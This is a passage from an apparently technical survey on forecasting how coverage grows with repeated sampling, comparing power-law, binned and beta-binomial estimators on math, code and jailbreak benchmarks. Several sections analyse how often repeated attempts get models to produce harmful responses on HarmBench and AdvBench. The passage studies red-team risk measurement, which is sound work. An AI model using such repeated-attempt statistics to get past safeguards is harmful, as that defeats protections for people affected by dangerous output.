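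*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) modeled repeated sampling with a beta distribution before Schaeffer and colleagues proved their general result. In its fits, the parameter that governs the hardest problems was typically about 0.35.

Not every distribution with many hard prompts produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyze the reciprocal distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/p above some positive minimum and zero below it. Its failure rate eventually falls exponentially, because no prompt has a success probability below that minimum.

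The theorems describe large k, where coverage is close to 100%, so they don't explain why the exponentiated power law often fits at low coverage too. For the smallest Pythia model on MATH, the fitted curve reaches only about 26% at 10,000 samples. The failure rate there is 0.74 and −log(coverage) is 1.34, so the two are no longer interchangeable.

*DecompRL* (2026) considers the whole curve, treating a problem with single-attempt success probability p as taking 1/p samples to solve. An exact exponentiated power law then corresponds to a Gumbel distribution of −log p, which is a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail toward the hard problems. Gumbel distributions arise from taking the largest of many random quantities, so *DecompRL* suggests that each problem may have several kinds of difficulty, with the worst one determining how hard it is. This explanation is plausible, but the derivation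 doesn't test it. For small p, the resulting distribution of p has the same left tail as in the theorems.

### Pythia, frontier models and the Llama exception

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the estimated single-attempt probabilities had left tails that looked like power laws for the Pythia models on MATH and most of the frontier models on HarmBench. Scaled versions of the beta distribution and the closely related Kumaraswamy distribution fitted these estimates well. The scaling mattered because the highest p in a set was often only 0.01 or 0.1, whereas the standard versions of both distributions extend to 1.

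The table gives some of the exponents they fitted to the coverage curves, with the increase in samples needed to cut −log(coverage) in half.

| Model | Prompts | Exponent b | Increase in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | 0.194 | 36 times |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | 0.315 | 9 times |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | 0.370 | 6.5 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HarmBench | 0.256 | 15 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HarmBench | 0.312 | 9.2 times |
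| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 0.395 | 5.8 times |
| GPT-4o Mini | HarmBench | 0.492 | 4.1 times |

All of these exponents are well below 1, so if the theorems apply, the density of prompts rises as p approaches 0 for each of these models.

The Pythia exponents also cast doubt on forecasting a small model's curve by sliding a large model's curve sideways, which works only if both have the same b. By the fitted formulas, Pythia 12B needs about 160 times as many samples for 90% coverage as for 50%, while Pythia 70M needs about 16,500 times as many. The 70M ratio is itself an extrapolation, because both coverage levels would take far more than the 10,000 samples drawn, but a forecast that used the 12B ratio instead would be off by a factor of about 100.

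Theory does not settle whether a better-trained model should have a larger exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which some test cases have much noisier targets than others. Once the predictor has no bias, the slope at large k depends only on how many very noisy cases there are, and more training data doesn't change it. The Pythia exponents rise with model size, but these models may be far from the zero-bias limit.

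Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the only model on HarmBench whose failure curve fell faster than any power law, so its coverage of harmful responses rose much faster than the other models' did. Its curve on each individual prompt was still exponential. But every prompt produced at least one harmful response within the sampling budget, so there was no left tail of very hard prompts to slow the decline of the average.

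*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof to cover such cases. If the density near zero is at most a constant times exp(−c/p^a), with c and a positive, then average failure falls faster than every power of k. Some prompts can still be extremely hard under this condition, but they become rare so quickly as p approaches zero that they don't slow the fall to a power law.

The one model without a power law was also the one without a left tail, which supports the explanation. But the support is limited, because the coverage curve and the difficulty distribution come from the same success counts and are mathematically linked. The absence of a tail has also been shown only for these 159 prompts. A larger or harder set might include requests that Llama almost never answers, and the curve for that set would rise more slowly.

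Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why difficulties are spread in this way. The first is that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties and avoid sets that are too easy or too hard. The second is that researchers are more likely to take an interest in a curve if it follows a neat law. If either is right, the power law is partly a result of how people choose prompts, and there would be no reason to expect the same exponent, or any power law, on the prompts that a deployed model receives.

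### Fitting the difficulties instead of the curve

The usual way to estimate b is to compute coverage at many values of k and fit a straight line to −log(coverage) against k, both on logarithmic scales. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a distributional estimator, which fits the difficulty distribution and derives the coverage curve from it.

The obstacle is that prompts with no successes have an estimated p of zero, where a beta density is zero or infinite. The estimator avoids choosing a value between 0 and 1/n for each of these prompts and uses only how many there are. Kazdan and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

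1. For each prompt, divide the number of successes by n, the number of samples.
2. Set the top of the scaled beta distribution at the highest of these rates, multiplied by (n + 1)/n.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins on a logarithmic scale and count the prompts in each. Every prompt without a success goes into the lowest bin.
4. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
5. Use α as the exponent, or compute coverage at any k from the fitted distribution.

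The exponent b can be estimated from the counts. Suppose a quarter of the prompts have p below 1 in 100 and an eighth have p below 1 in 1,000. The share halves when the threshold falls tenfold, so b is about 0.3. An evaluator with 1,000 samples per prompt can estimate both shares reasonably well without knowing how hard any prompt in the lowest bin is. The estimator then assumes that the same pattern continues inside that bin.

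With all the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents for Pythia. They agreed less well on HarmBench, where sampling on each prompt stopped at the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this stopping rule explains the gap, because their method assumes a fixed number of samples.

A test on artificial data with a known exponent compared how accurately the two methods recovered it from only some of the prompts and samples. The distributional estimator's relative error was about ten times smaller than the line fit's, and it matched the line fit's accuracy with between 100 and 10,000 times less sampling. It also did well when the data came from a different distribution than the one it fitted.

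An accurate exponent matters a great deal for long extrapolations. If the true exponent is 0.3, a 30% error in it changes the forecast failure rate by a factor of 1.5 over a hundredfold extrapolation, while a 3% error changes it by only 4%. But the test used artificial data that followed a power law, so it measured how well the method recovers a known exponent and did not show whether real difficulties keep following the same law below the measured range. Kazdan and colleagues note that the original work used the method to estimate the slope and did not forecast coverage beyond the samples drawn. They later found that the binning puts too much weight on hard prompts.

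### Which prompts decide the forecast

Suppose an evaluator has 100 samples per prompt and wants to predict coverage at 10,000. If the left tail has b = 0.3, about 92% of the failure remaining at 10,000 samples comes from prompts with p below 1 in 10,000. Each of these prompts has at least a 99% chance of failing all of the first 100 samples, so in the data they look the same as one another and as many prompts with p of 1 in 500, which the model would almost certainly solve within 10,000 samples.

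Since the forecast depends mostly on these badly measured prompts, more samples on the easy ones would hardly help. Coverage at 10,000 samples is practically the same whether an easy prompt has p = 0.3 or p = 0.6. The evaluator must either sample the hard prompts more or assume a shape for the left tail of the distribution of p. Whether success counts alone can ever determine that shape is a separate problem.

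The exponent also doesn't give the difficulty of any particular prompt. With b = 0.3, the model should solve about half of the prompts still unsolved at 10,000 samples by the time it has drawn 100,000, provided the power law continues. This prediction applies to the group, and prompts within it can differ widely. One may have p of 1 in 20,000 and be nearly certain to be solved within 100,000 samples, while another may have p of one in a trillion and fail on every sample anyone could realistically draw. A developer who wants to know whether a model would comply with one specific dangerous request within a million attempts needs an estimate of p for that request.

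## Predicting 10,000 attempts from a small budget

Drawing 10,000 samples on each of 128 problems takes 1.28 million samples, more than most evaluators can draw for every model they test. Kazdan and colleagues asked how accurately coverage could be forecast from a budget of one to 100 samples per prompt, and how to divide those samples among the prompts. They compared forecasting methods on data where the coverage at 10,000 samples was already known, so they could check each forecast against it. The original power-law fits didn't test forecasting in this way because they used the whole curve.

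### Problems with fitting a line to the curve

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line to the coverage curve, treats the points as independent observations, although they all come from the same success counts. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if a prompt has at least one success and one failure, its estimated coverage at one value of k determines the estimate at every other value.

Least squares also gives every point the same weight, although the points differ enormously in precision. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and 100 samples, the estimate at k = 1 has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. At k = 100, the standard deviation is 48 percentage points, because the estimate there is always either 0 or 1.

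Kazdan and colleagues add that some data sets may not follow a power law at all, and that even a true power law may hold only at values of k that a small budget never reaches. They illustrate this with a failure rate made of two terms:

failure(k) = A k^(−a) + B k^(−b),

where A is much larger than B, but a is also larger than b. The first term dominates at small k and shrinks faster, so the second determines what happens in the long run. Suppose A = 0.5, a = 0.5, B = 0.05 and b = 0.1. The second term overtakes the first at about 316 samples. The table shows what happens if an evaluator with 100 samples per prompt draws a power law through the failure rates at 10 and 100.

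| Attempts | True failure rate | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 1.3% | 0.24% |

The fitted exponent is 0.38, while the true curve eventually has an exponent of 0.1. At a million attempts, the forecast failure rate is too low by a factor of more than five.

Fitting the distribution of difficulties avoids the problem of correlated points, and Schaeffer and colleagues had already done this by sorting observed success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues tested the binned fit on 10,000 artificial problems whose success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 100 samples on each. The fit put far too much weight on the left tail, which they attribute to the bin widths. Another likely cause is that binning treats each observed rate as the true p. A prompt with p = 0.01 often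 fails all 100 samples and lands in the lowest bin with prompts that may be thousands of times harder.

They also object that the binned method sets the highest possible p using a rule for uniform distributions, which has no justification for a beta distribution. They worked out a proper likelihood for a beta distribution with an adjustable upper limit, but found that the extra parameter did not improve the forecasts.

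### The beta-binomial model

Their alternative keeps the beta distribution and drops the bins. It assumes that each prompt's p comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the number of successes on the prompt is then binomial. The probability of c successes in n samples is

C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Multiplying this expression over all the prompts gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the α and β that make it largest. Nobody has to estimate p for any single prompt, so prompts with no successes need no special treatment. The number of samples can also differ from prompt to prompt.

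The forecast is one minus the failure rate of the fitted beta distribution, which is shorter to write with the beta function:

coverage(k) = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

For example, suppose an evaluator draws two samples on each of 80 prompts. The model fails both on 50 prompts, succeeds once on 20 and succeeds twice on 10. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the predicted probabilities of zero, one and two successes are exactly 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. These match the observed shares, so no other values can fit better. The middle column of the table gives the forecast from this fit.

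| Attempts | Counts of 50, 20 and 10 | Counts of 50, 18 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| 100 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| 10,000 | 98.9% | 96.9% |

The last column shows the forecast if two of the 80 prompts had each produced two successes instead of one. The model does slightly better in this case and leaves the same number of prompts unsolved, yet the forecast failure rate at 10,000 attempts nearly triples, from 1.1% to 3.1%. The extra successes make the prompts look more varied, so the fit moves α from 0.5 to 0.36 and puts more weight on success rates near zero. The beta distribution has only two parameters, so results on easy prompts help determine the shape of the tail, where there are no data.

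More samples would make the fit steadier, but the link between easy and hard prompts comes from the choice of a beta distribution, so it remains at any budget. That link contributes to a large prediction error on GSM8K, which the next section covers.

The fitted distribution can also help an evaluator decide whether to keep sampling. In the first case above, eight more samples on each of the 50 unsolved prompts should solve about 23 of them. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* develops this use for coding tasks, combining the distribution across tasks with each task's results to estimate coverage and judge when further sampling is likely to help.

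### Spending more samples on the hard prompts

Because extra samples on easy prompts hardly improve the forecast, Kazdan and colleagues choose the prompt for each new sample as follows:

1. Find the prompts with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the fewest attempts.
3. Pick one of them at random.

At first every prompt has zero successes, so the model attempts them in turn. Once it solves a prompt, it doesn't attempt that prompt again until it has solved all the others.

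How much this method helps depends on how many prompts are hard. If a tenth of the prompts stay unsolved, each of those can get up to ten times as many samples as under an equal split, but if half stay unsolved, each gets at most twice as many. Kazdan and colleagues likewise found that the method helps most when difficulties are evenly spread or only a handful of prompts are very hard, and hardly at all when most prompts are hard. They had trouble isolating its benefit on their real data.

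Adaptive sampling does help on an artificial set of 100 problems, half with p = 0.3 and half impossible, where coverage at 1,000 attempts is 50%. When the budget was split equally across problems, the forecast was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew, because the fit could not separate impossible problems from hard ones. With adaptive sampling, the error fell quickly.

Stopping after a success would inflate a simple success rate. If an evaluator sampled a prompt with p = 0.3 until its first success, the observed rate would average about 52%. The beta-binomial fit doesn't have this problem. The algorithm picks prompts using only past results, so Kazdan and colleagues can show that the α and β that maximize the likelihood are the same as if the number of samples had been fixed in advance.

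They also prove that, as the budget grows without limit, the fit approaches the beta distribution that best matches the true success probabilities. They acknowledge that even this distribution may give the wrong coverage. The proof relies on every prompt eventually producing another success. If some prompts have p = 0, as in their artificial example, the algorithm eventually uses every remaining sample on them.

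For a simpler estimator, which plugs each observed success rate into (1 − p)^k, they derive the best way to divide a large budget. Each prompt should get samples in proportion to

√(p (1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 1 in 20,000 when k is 10,000. Prompts that are much easier or much harder than that should get almost no samples, the harder ones since they will very probably remain unsolved at k attempts whatever their exact p. The formula can't be used directly because it requires knowing p already. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, adaptive sampling came closer to this ideal than an equal split did.

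### The test against 10,000 samples

Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on MATH and CodeContests samples published by Brown and colleagues and on AdvBench samples from Hughes and colleagues. Each set had between 100 and 200 prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt, and they used three to six models on each. Line fitting and the binned fit used an equal number of samples from every prompt, while the beta-binomial fit used adaptive samples. They scored each method by the mean squared difference between forecast and actual coverage. In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 samples in total, or about 78 per problem on MATH and 71 on CodeContests. Their stated aim was to forecast up to 10,000 attempts, though the results section gives a range of 10 to 1,000.

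The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and data sets. On MATH, they had the lowest error for nearly every combination of budget and k. The binned fit consistently forecast too little coverage at large k, as expected given its excess weight in the left tail. Line fitting did particularly badly and often predicted coverage above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues chart the errors on real data but don't tabulate them. They report that for some models, the beta-binomial error was less than a tenth of the other methods' errors. Because the errors are squared, a tenfold reduction means a typical miss about a third as large, for example 3 percentage points instead of 10.

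When coverage is high, the squared error in coverage can be small even if the predicted failure rate is far off. If true coverage is 99%, a forecast of 97% has a squared error of only 0.0004, even though it predicts three times the true failure rate. Anyone who cares about the last few unsolved prompts would also want to see the error in the failure rate.

### The missing comparison

The equation Kazdan and colleagues give for the line-fitting method in this test makes the logarithm of coverage a straight line in log k. Coverage then follows an ordinary power law, which keeps rising past 100%. They attribute the method to Brown and colleagues and to Hughes and colleagues, but Brown and colleagues fitted an exponentiated power law, exp(−A k^(−b)), which can never exceed 100% and needs a second logarithm to become a straight line.

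The results confirm this, because Kazdan and colleagues had to cut forecasts above 100% back to 100% before computing the errors. That would never be necessary with the exponentiated power law, which can't exceed 100%. Their test therefore shows that the beta-binomial method beats a line in log coverage and the binned fit. It is not yet known whether the method also beats the exponentiated power law, the curve researchers use most.

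The table gives a rough comparison of three curves' forecasts for coverage at 10,000 attempts, based on figures from Singh and Singh. Each curve passes through the measured coverage at 16 and 1,000 attempts. The beta column uses the beta-binomial coverage formula, with α and β chosen to match those two points.

| Task and model | Line in log coverage | Exponentiated power law | Beta curve | Measured |
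|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 112% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 107% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 40.0% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 37.9% |

On MATH, the exponentiated power law and the beta curve are practically the same, while the line gives impossible predictions. On CodeContests, coverage is low enough that the line avoids this problem, and the exponentiated power law is the most accurate. So a good part of the reported advantage over regression probably comes from the poor choice of a line rather than from the beta-binomial model.

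Three cases are too few to settle the question. The inputs again come from all 10,000 samples and have little noise, whereas a proper likelihood should help most when inputs are noisy. The objections about correlated points and unequal precision also apply to fitting the exponentiated power law. That curve would be easy to add to the same test, since the MATH and CodeContests samples are public.

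### How far the test reaches

Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 samples cannot measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, so their "truth" can't be used to test a method's assumptions about much harder prompts.

Kazdan and colleagues also say that frontier developers need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger. Over a 100,000-fold extrapolation, an error of 0.1 in the exponent makes the forecast failure rate wrong by a factor of 3.2. But developers can also start with far more samples, which Kazdan and colleagues think might make power-law fitting more viable. For any positive α, the beta-binomial forecast eventually rises to 100%, so like the exponentiated power law, it assumes that coverage has no ceiling below 100%.

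### Forecasts across token budgets

Success also depends on how long the model may write. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) used a beta-binomial model to forecast coverage at different token limits. They drew ten responses to each of 2,787 MATH questions from ten model configurations, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They used 1,400 of the questions to fit a model of when responses finish and whether they are correct. It predicts p for a new question at any limit up to 4,096, using only the question's text and the choice of model.

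One way to forecast coverage is to put the predicted p directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Jiang and colleagues instead corrected the prediction for systematic error and used it as the mean of a beta distribution. They estimated the distribution's spread separately for each configuration. The table compares the two methods on the other 1,387 questions, averaged over configurations, with ten attempts per question.

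| Token limit | Predicted p used directly | Beta-binomial | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9.8% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 256 | 40.6% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| 512 | 90.1% | 52.1% | 51.4% |
| 1,024 | 99.3% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.8% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| 4,096 | 99.9% | 93.9% | 95.8% |

At the highest limit, the direct method predicted 87.1% single-attempt success, close to the measured 87.3%, but overestimated coverage at ten attempts by four percentage points. Questions with the same predicted p can have very different true values of p, and the direct method doesn't account for this.

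Across six token limits and one to ten attempts, the beta-binomial forecasts of average coverage were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points. The error rose to 6.4 points when Jiang and colleagues used a model that ignored how completion rates change over the course of a response. The beta-binomial forecasts were less accurate at the extremes. At 4,096 tokens, the forecast share of unsolved questions was 6.1%, while the measured share was 4.2%. Correcting each limit separately reduced that error but could produce forecasts in which a longer limit lowers coverage.

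These forecasts go no further than the ten attempts drawn for each question, so the study tests how well the method carries over to new questions, not how well it extrapolates to more attempts. Coverage also depended heavily on the token limit. Ten attempts at 512 tokens solved 51% of the questions, while a single attempt at 4,096 tokens solved 87%. An exponentiated power law through the coverage measured at one and ten attempts with the 512-token limit would reach 87% at about 250,000 attempts.

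## What a fixed number of samples per prompt leaves undetermined

The forecasts so far all rely on an assumed shape for the left tail of the difficulty distribution, because a small number of samples provides so little information about it. Singh and Singh proved in 2026 that, in general, even a million prompts don't determine the shape without such an assumption if the number of samples per prompt stays the same.

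In the simplest case, a model gets one sample per prompt and succeeds on 10% of a very large set. Every prompt may have a success probability of p = 0.1, so that about 0.003% of prompts (0.9^100) would be expected to remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Or the model could always succeed on one prompt in ten and never on the others, which would leave 90% unsolved. Sampling another million prompts once each would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict a 10% success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* gives a similar pair of models, one with p = 0.5 on every problem and one that always solves half the problems and never the rest.

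### Two samples per prompt

A second sample separates the two explanations. Both samples would succeed on 1% of prompts if every p is 0.1, and on 10% if one prompt in ten always succeeds. But other explanations remain. In the earlier beta-binomial example, two samples per prompt gave no success on 62.5% of prompts, one on 25% and two on 12.5%. Suppose these shares are exact. A beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5 fits them perfectly, and so do both of these populations:

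- **Half impossible:** half the prompts have p = 0 and the other half have p = 1/2.
- **None impossible:** one prompt in ten has p = 1 and the rest have p = 1/6.

| Attempts | Failure, none impossible | Failure, beta distribution | Failure, half impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 52.1% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.000001% | 11.2% | 50.0% |
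| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1.1% | 50.0% |

These two populations give the lowest and highest failure rates possible for any distribution that fits the three shares. The range between them is called the identified set. At 10,000 attempts it runs from practically zero to 50%, so the beta-binomial forecast of 1.1% comes almost entirely from the choice of a beta distribution.

### Why the counts stop at n

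The average of p^j over the prompts is the j-th moment of the difficulty distribution, written m_j. With n samples, the share of prompts with exactly c successes is the average of

C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c).

When multiplied out, this expression contains no power of p above n, so it depends only on the first n moments. Conversely, an evaluator who knows all the shares can solve for those moments. The counts therefore contain exactly the same information as m_1 to m_n.

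Failure after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which contains powers of p up to k. If k is at most n, the counts determine it. For three attempts, it is

failure(3) = 1 − 3m_1 + 3m_2 − m_3.

In the example, two samples per prompt give m_1 = 0.25 and m_2 = 0.125, so failure(3) is 0.625 − m_3. With those values, m_3 can be anywhere from 0.0625 to about 0.104, which gives the range in the table.

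Singh and Singh prove that for every n and every k above n, two difficulty distributions exist that produce the same expected counts at n samples but different failure rates at k. They construct such a pair by taking a uniform distribution and adding a small multiple of the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1 to get the second distribution. The product of this polynomial with any polynomial of degree n or less integrates to zero, so adding it changes none of the expected counts, but it does change the failure rate at every k above n.

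*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) considers a large collection of biased coins, each flipped t times, and shows that the results contain no information about the distribution of biases beyond its first t moments. With enough coins, the error in the estimated distribution falls in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/√t when using each coin's observed rate. But for any estimation method, the average error exceeds 1/(4t) on some population, however many coins there are.

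Tian and colleagues measure error as the average distance the estimated biases would have to move to match the true ones. At 100 flips the limit is 0.0025, which is negligible for most purposes. But if every prompt's success probability p moved from 0.0025 to zero, coverage at 10,000 attempts would fall from nearly 100% to zero.

For cases with more flips per coin, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) gives a best achievable error proportional to 1/√(t log N), where t is the number of flips per coin and N is the number of coins. Going from 1,000 coins to a million doubles log N, so it improves this rate only as much as doubling the flips per coin.

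Ecologists have a related problem when they estimate an animal population's size from repeated trapping. *Minimum chi-square method for estimating population size in capture-recapture experiments* describes Link's 2003 result that populations of very different sizes can produce roughly the same capture records.

In exceptional cases, the first n moments allow only one distribution. Tian and colleagues describe coins flipped twice each, where a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and the other half land once each way. Nearly every coin must then be fair, because any spread in the biases would make more coins land the same way twice. Similarly, exact counts at 64 samples would determine a difficulty distribution with at most 32 different values of p, all strictly between 0 and 1.

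### Identical counts at 64 samples

Singh and Singh compare a uniform distribution of p with a distribution on a finite list of values, chosen by a standard method of numerical integration called Gauss–Legendre quadrature. A list of 33 values is enough for the two distributions to produce identical counts at 64 samples per prompt. The hardest prompts on that list have p of about 1 in 780.

| Attempts | Failure, uniform distribution | Failure, 33 values |
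|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| 1,000 | 0.100% | 0.092% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.0000008% |

The failure rate follows a power law under the uniform distribution but eventually falls exponentially under the 33 values. The two rates are still close at 1,000 attempts, but at 10,000 attempts they differ by a factor of about 12,000.

Singh and Singh also give pairs of smooth distributions with identical success counts, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on difficulties taking only 33 exact values. In one pair, both failure curves follow a power law with the same exponent, but one ends up five times as high as the other. In another pair, the exponents differ. A tenfold increase in attempts eventually cuts failure by a factor of 100 under one distribution and by only 10 under the other. So even if an evaluator knows that the left tail follows a power law, success counts at a fixed depth don't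 determine its exponent.

### How wide the range is on real problems

To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh reanalyzed four sets of samples published by Brown and colleagues, treating each problem's observed success rate over 10,000 samples as its true p. They calculated the exact counts an evaluator would get from 16 or 64 samples on each of infinitely many problems with the same mix of difficulties. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts that fit those counts.

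| Task and model | Failure at 16 | Failure at 1,000 | Range at 1,000 from 16 samples | Range at 1,000 from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.1% | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 19.3% | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.80% | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

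With 16 samples, the highest possible share of unsolved prompts is 2,612 times the lowest for the larger model on MATH, but only about 1.5 times on CodeContests. In percentage points, the CodeContests range is wider, since coverage could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, while the MATH range covers less than eight points. The ratio is more useful for studying the last unsolved prompts, and the range in points for estimating how many problems the model will solve.

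With 64 samples the ranges nearly vanish. On GSM8K, the relative width is about 10^−46, because practically all the remaining failure comes from the one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000. Every other problem has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing 64 times in a row. So in an endless supply of such problems, almost all of those with no success in 64 samples, or exactly one, are copies of the hard problem. The ratio of these two groups' sizes gives the hard problem's p, and the size of the group with two successes confirms that p is a single value. On MATH, several problems with different small values of p contribute to the failure, so a relative uncertainty of about 3% remains.

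But these narrow ranges depend on exact counts, which no evaluator has. Someone who drew 64 samples on each of the 127 GSM8K problems would probably see one problem with no successes. Its p could be zero or almost 5%, so the failure rate at 1,000 attempts could be 0.8% or practically nothing. To find even ten problems with exactly one success, the evaluator would need more than 16,000 problems with this mix of difficulties. The calculation also failed at 64 samples in all four cases when run at ordinary computer precision, about 16 digits. Singh and Singh used 120 digits.

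A forecast may be at risk if some prompts have p between 1/k and 1/n. Such prompts are hard enough that n samples give little information about them, but easy enough that many will be solved within k attempts. Their presence is only a rough warning sign, however. On GSM8K, all the failure at 1,000 attempts comes from a problem in that interval, yet exact counts at 64 samples leave almost no ambiguity.

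Even the easy problems affect the width of the range. Singh and Singh made artificial sets of 128 problems. They kept the same nine hard problems in each set and varied only the other 119, which all had p of at least 0.2. The failure rate at 1,000 attempts was the same in every set. With 16 samples, the top of the range was 27 times the bottom when the easy problems were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.825, but less than twice the bottom when they lay between 0.45 and 0.6. With a wide spread, there are probably more ways to change p for the hard problems and offset the effect on the counts by adjusting p for the easy ones.

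### The beta-binomial miss on GSM8K

A beta-binomial fit gives a single forecast, although the counts alone give only a range. Singh and Singh fitted one to the exact counts at 64 samples and forecast the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. For this comparison, they smoothed the success rates by adding half a success and one sample to each problem's record, then computed 95% intervals for the resulting failure rate on these particular problems.

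| Task and model | Failure at 1,000, with 95% interval | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

Three of the forecasts are somewhat too pessimistic. The GSM8K forecast is far too optimistic, understating failure by a factor of about 210 against the central estimate and more than 85 against the low end of the interval. A beta distribution that fits the 126 easier problems has hardly any weight near zero, and with two parameters it can't add a separate cluster for one very hard problem.

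Measured in coverage, though, the GSM8K forecast is off by only 0.2 percentage points, while the CodeContests forecast is off by more than 4. GSM8K would therefore rank as the best of the four forecasts under the squared-error score that Kazdan and colleagues used.

Singh and Singh's comparison also leaves out adaptive sampling, the half of Kazdan and colleagues' method that gives hard prompts extra samples. One of Kazdan and colleagues' artificial sets closely resembles GSM8K, with a single problem at p = 1 in 10,000 and all the others between 0.1 and 0.3. On that kind of set, they found adaptive sampling gave much better forecasts than an equal split. The GSM8K miss is therefore evidence against the beta-binomial fit with equal sampling, but nobody has yet reported how the full method does on those problems.

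### What to assume about problems never solved

Smoothing matters most for problems with no successes. Their raw success rate is zero, which implies they can never be solved, while smoothing gives each one a success probability p of about 1 in 20,000. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, so smoothing alone lowers its estimated failure rate at 1,000 attempts from 71.3% to about 68%. The beta-binomial forecast of 72.3% is about one point from the raw figure but four points from the smoothed one. Singh and Singh conclude that the forecast looks accurate against the raw figure partly because the 87 problems are counted as impossible.

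However, the samples support the raw figure at this k. If p were 1 in 20,000 on each of the 87 problems, 10,000 samples per problem should have solved about 34 of them, but they solved none. Since all 870,000 samples failed, the 87 probabilities add up to less than about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that bound, 1,000 attempts per problem would solve fewer than 0.3 of these problems on average, which is about 0.2 points of coverage. The smoothing therefore overstates coverage here, and the beta-binomial forecast is better than the table suggests.

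None of this proves that the 87 problems are impossible. Labels based on zero counts also change with the amount of testing. Under the sorting rule that Chakma and colleagues examined, the set of retained problems continues to shrink as training runs are added. On GSM8K, the model solved every problem at least once, so choosing between raw and smoothed rates makes almost no difference, and the large beta-binomial error remains either way.

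### A bound from one number

An evaluator can also bound failure at k attempts from nothing but the failure rate at n. If q is the average failure rate at n samples and k is larger than n, then

q^(k/n) ≤ failure(k) ≤ q.

Let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that all n samples fail on a given prompt. The chance that all k attempts fail is then X^(k/n). Since X lies between 0 and 1 and k/n is above 1, X^(k/n) can't exceed X, and averaging over prompts gives the upper limit. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. Because X^(k/n) is a convex function of X, its average over prompts is at least the average of X raised to the power k/n.

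In Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a 17.1% failure rate on MATH at 100 samples. Given only that figure, the failure rate at 10,000 samples could be anywhere from 0.171^100, or about 2 in 10^77, to 17.1%. The measured rate is 1.6%. The rate would be at the lower limit if every problem had a success probability p of about 1.75% per sample, and at the upper limit if 17.1% of the problems were impossible and the model always solved the rest. Even at 200 samples, the failure rate could be anywhere from 2.9% to 17.1%.

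That calculation treats the 17.1% as exact. With a limited number of prompts, q is itself uncertain, so Singh and Singh first compute a 95% confidence interval for it and then apply the bound to both ends. In simulated evaluations with 16 samples on each of 128 MATH problems, the typical interval for failure at 1,000 attempts ran from about 10^−38 to 42%. All 20,000 simulated intervals contained the true value, as expected for intervals this wide.

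Using the full set of counts would give a narrower interval, but Singh and Singh did not calculate that interval for a limited number of prompts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, mention separate work by Dewasurendra on finite-sample intervals and the limits of extrapolating beyond the samples drawn.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

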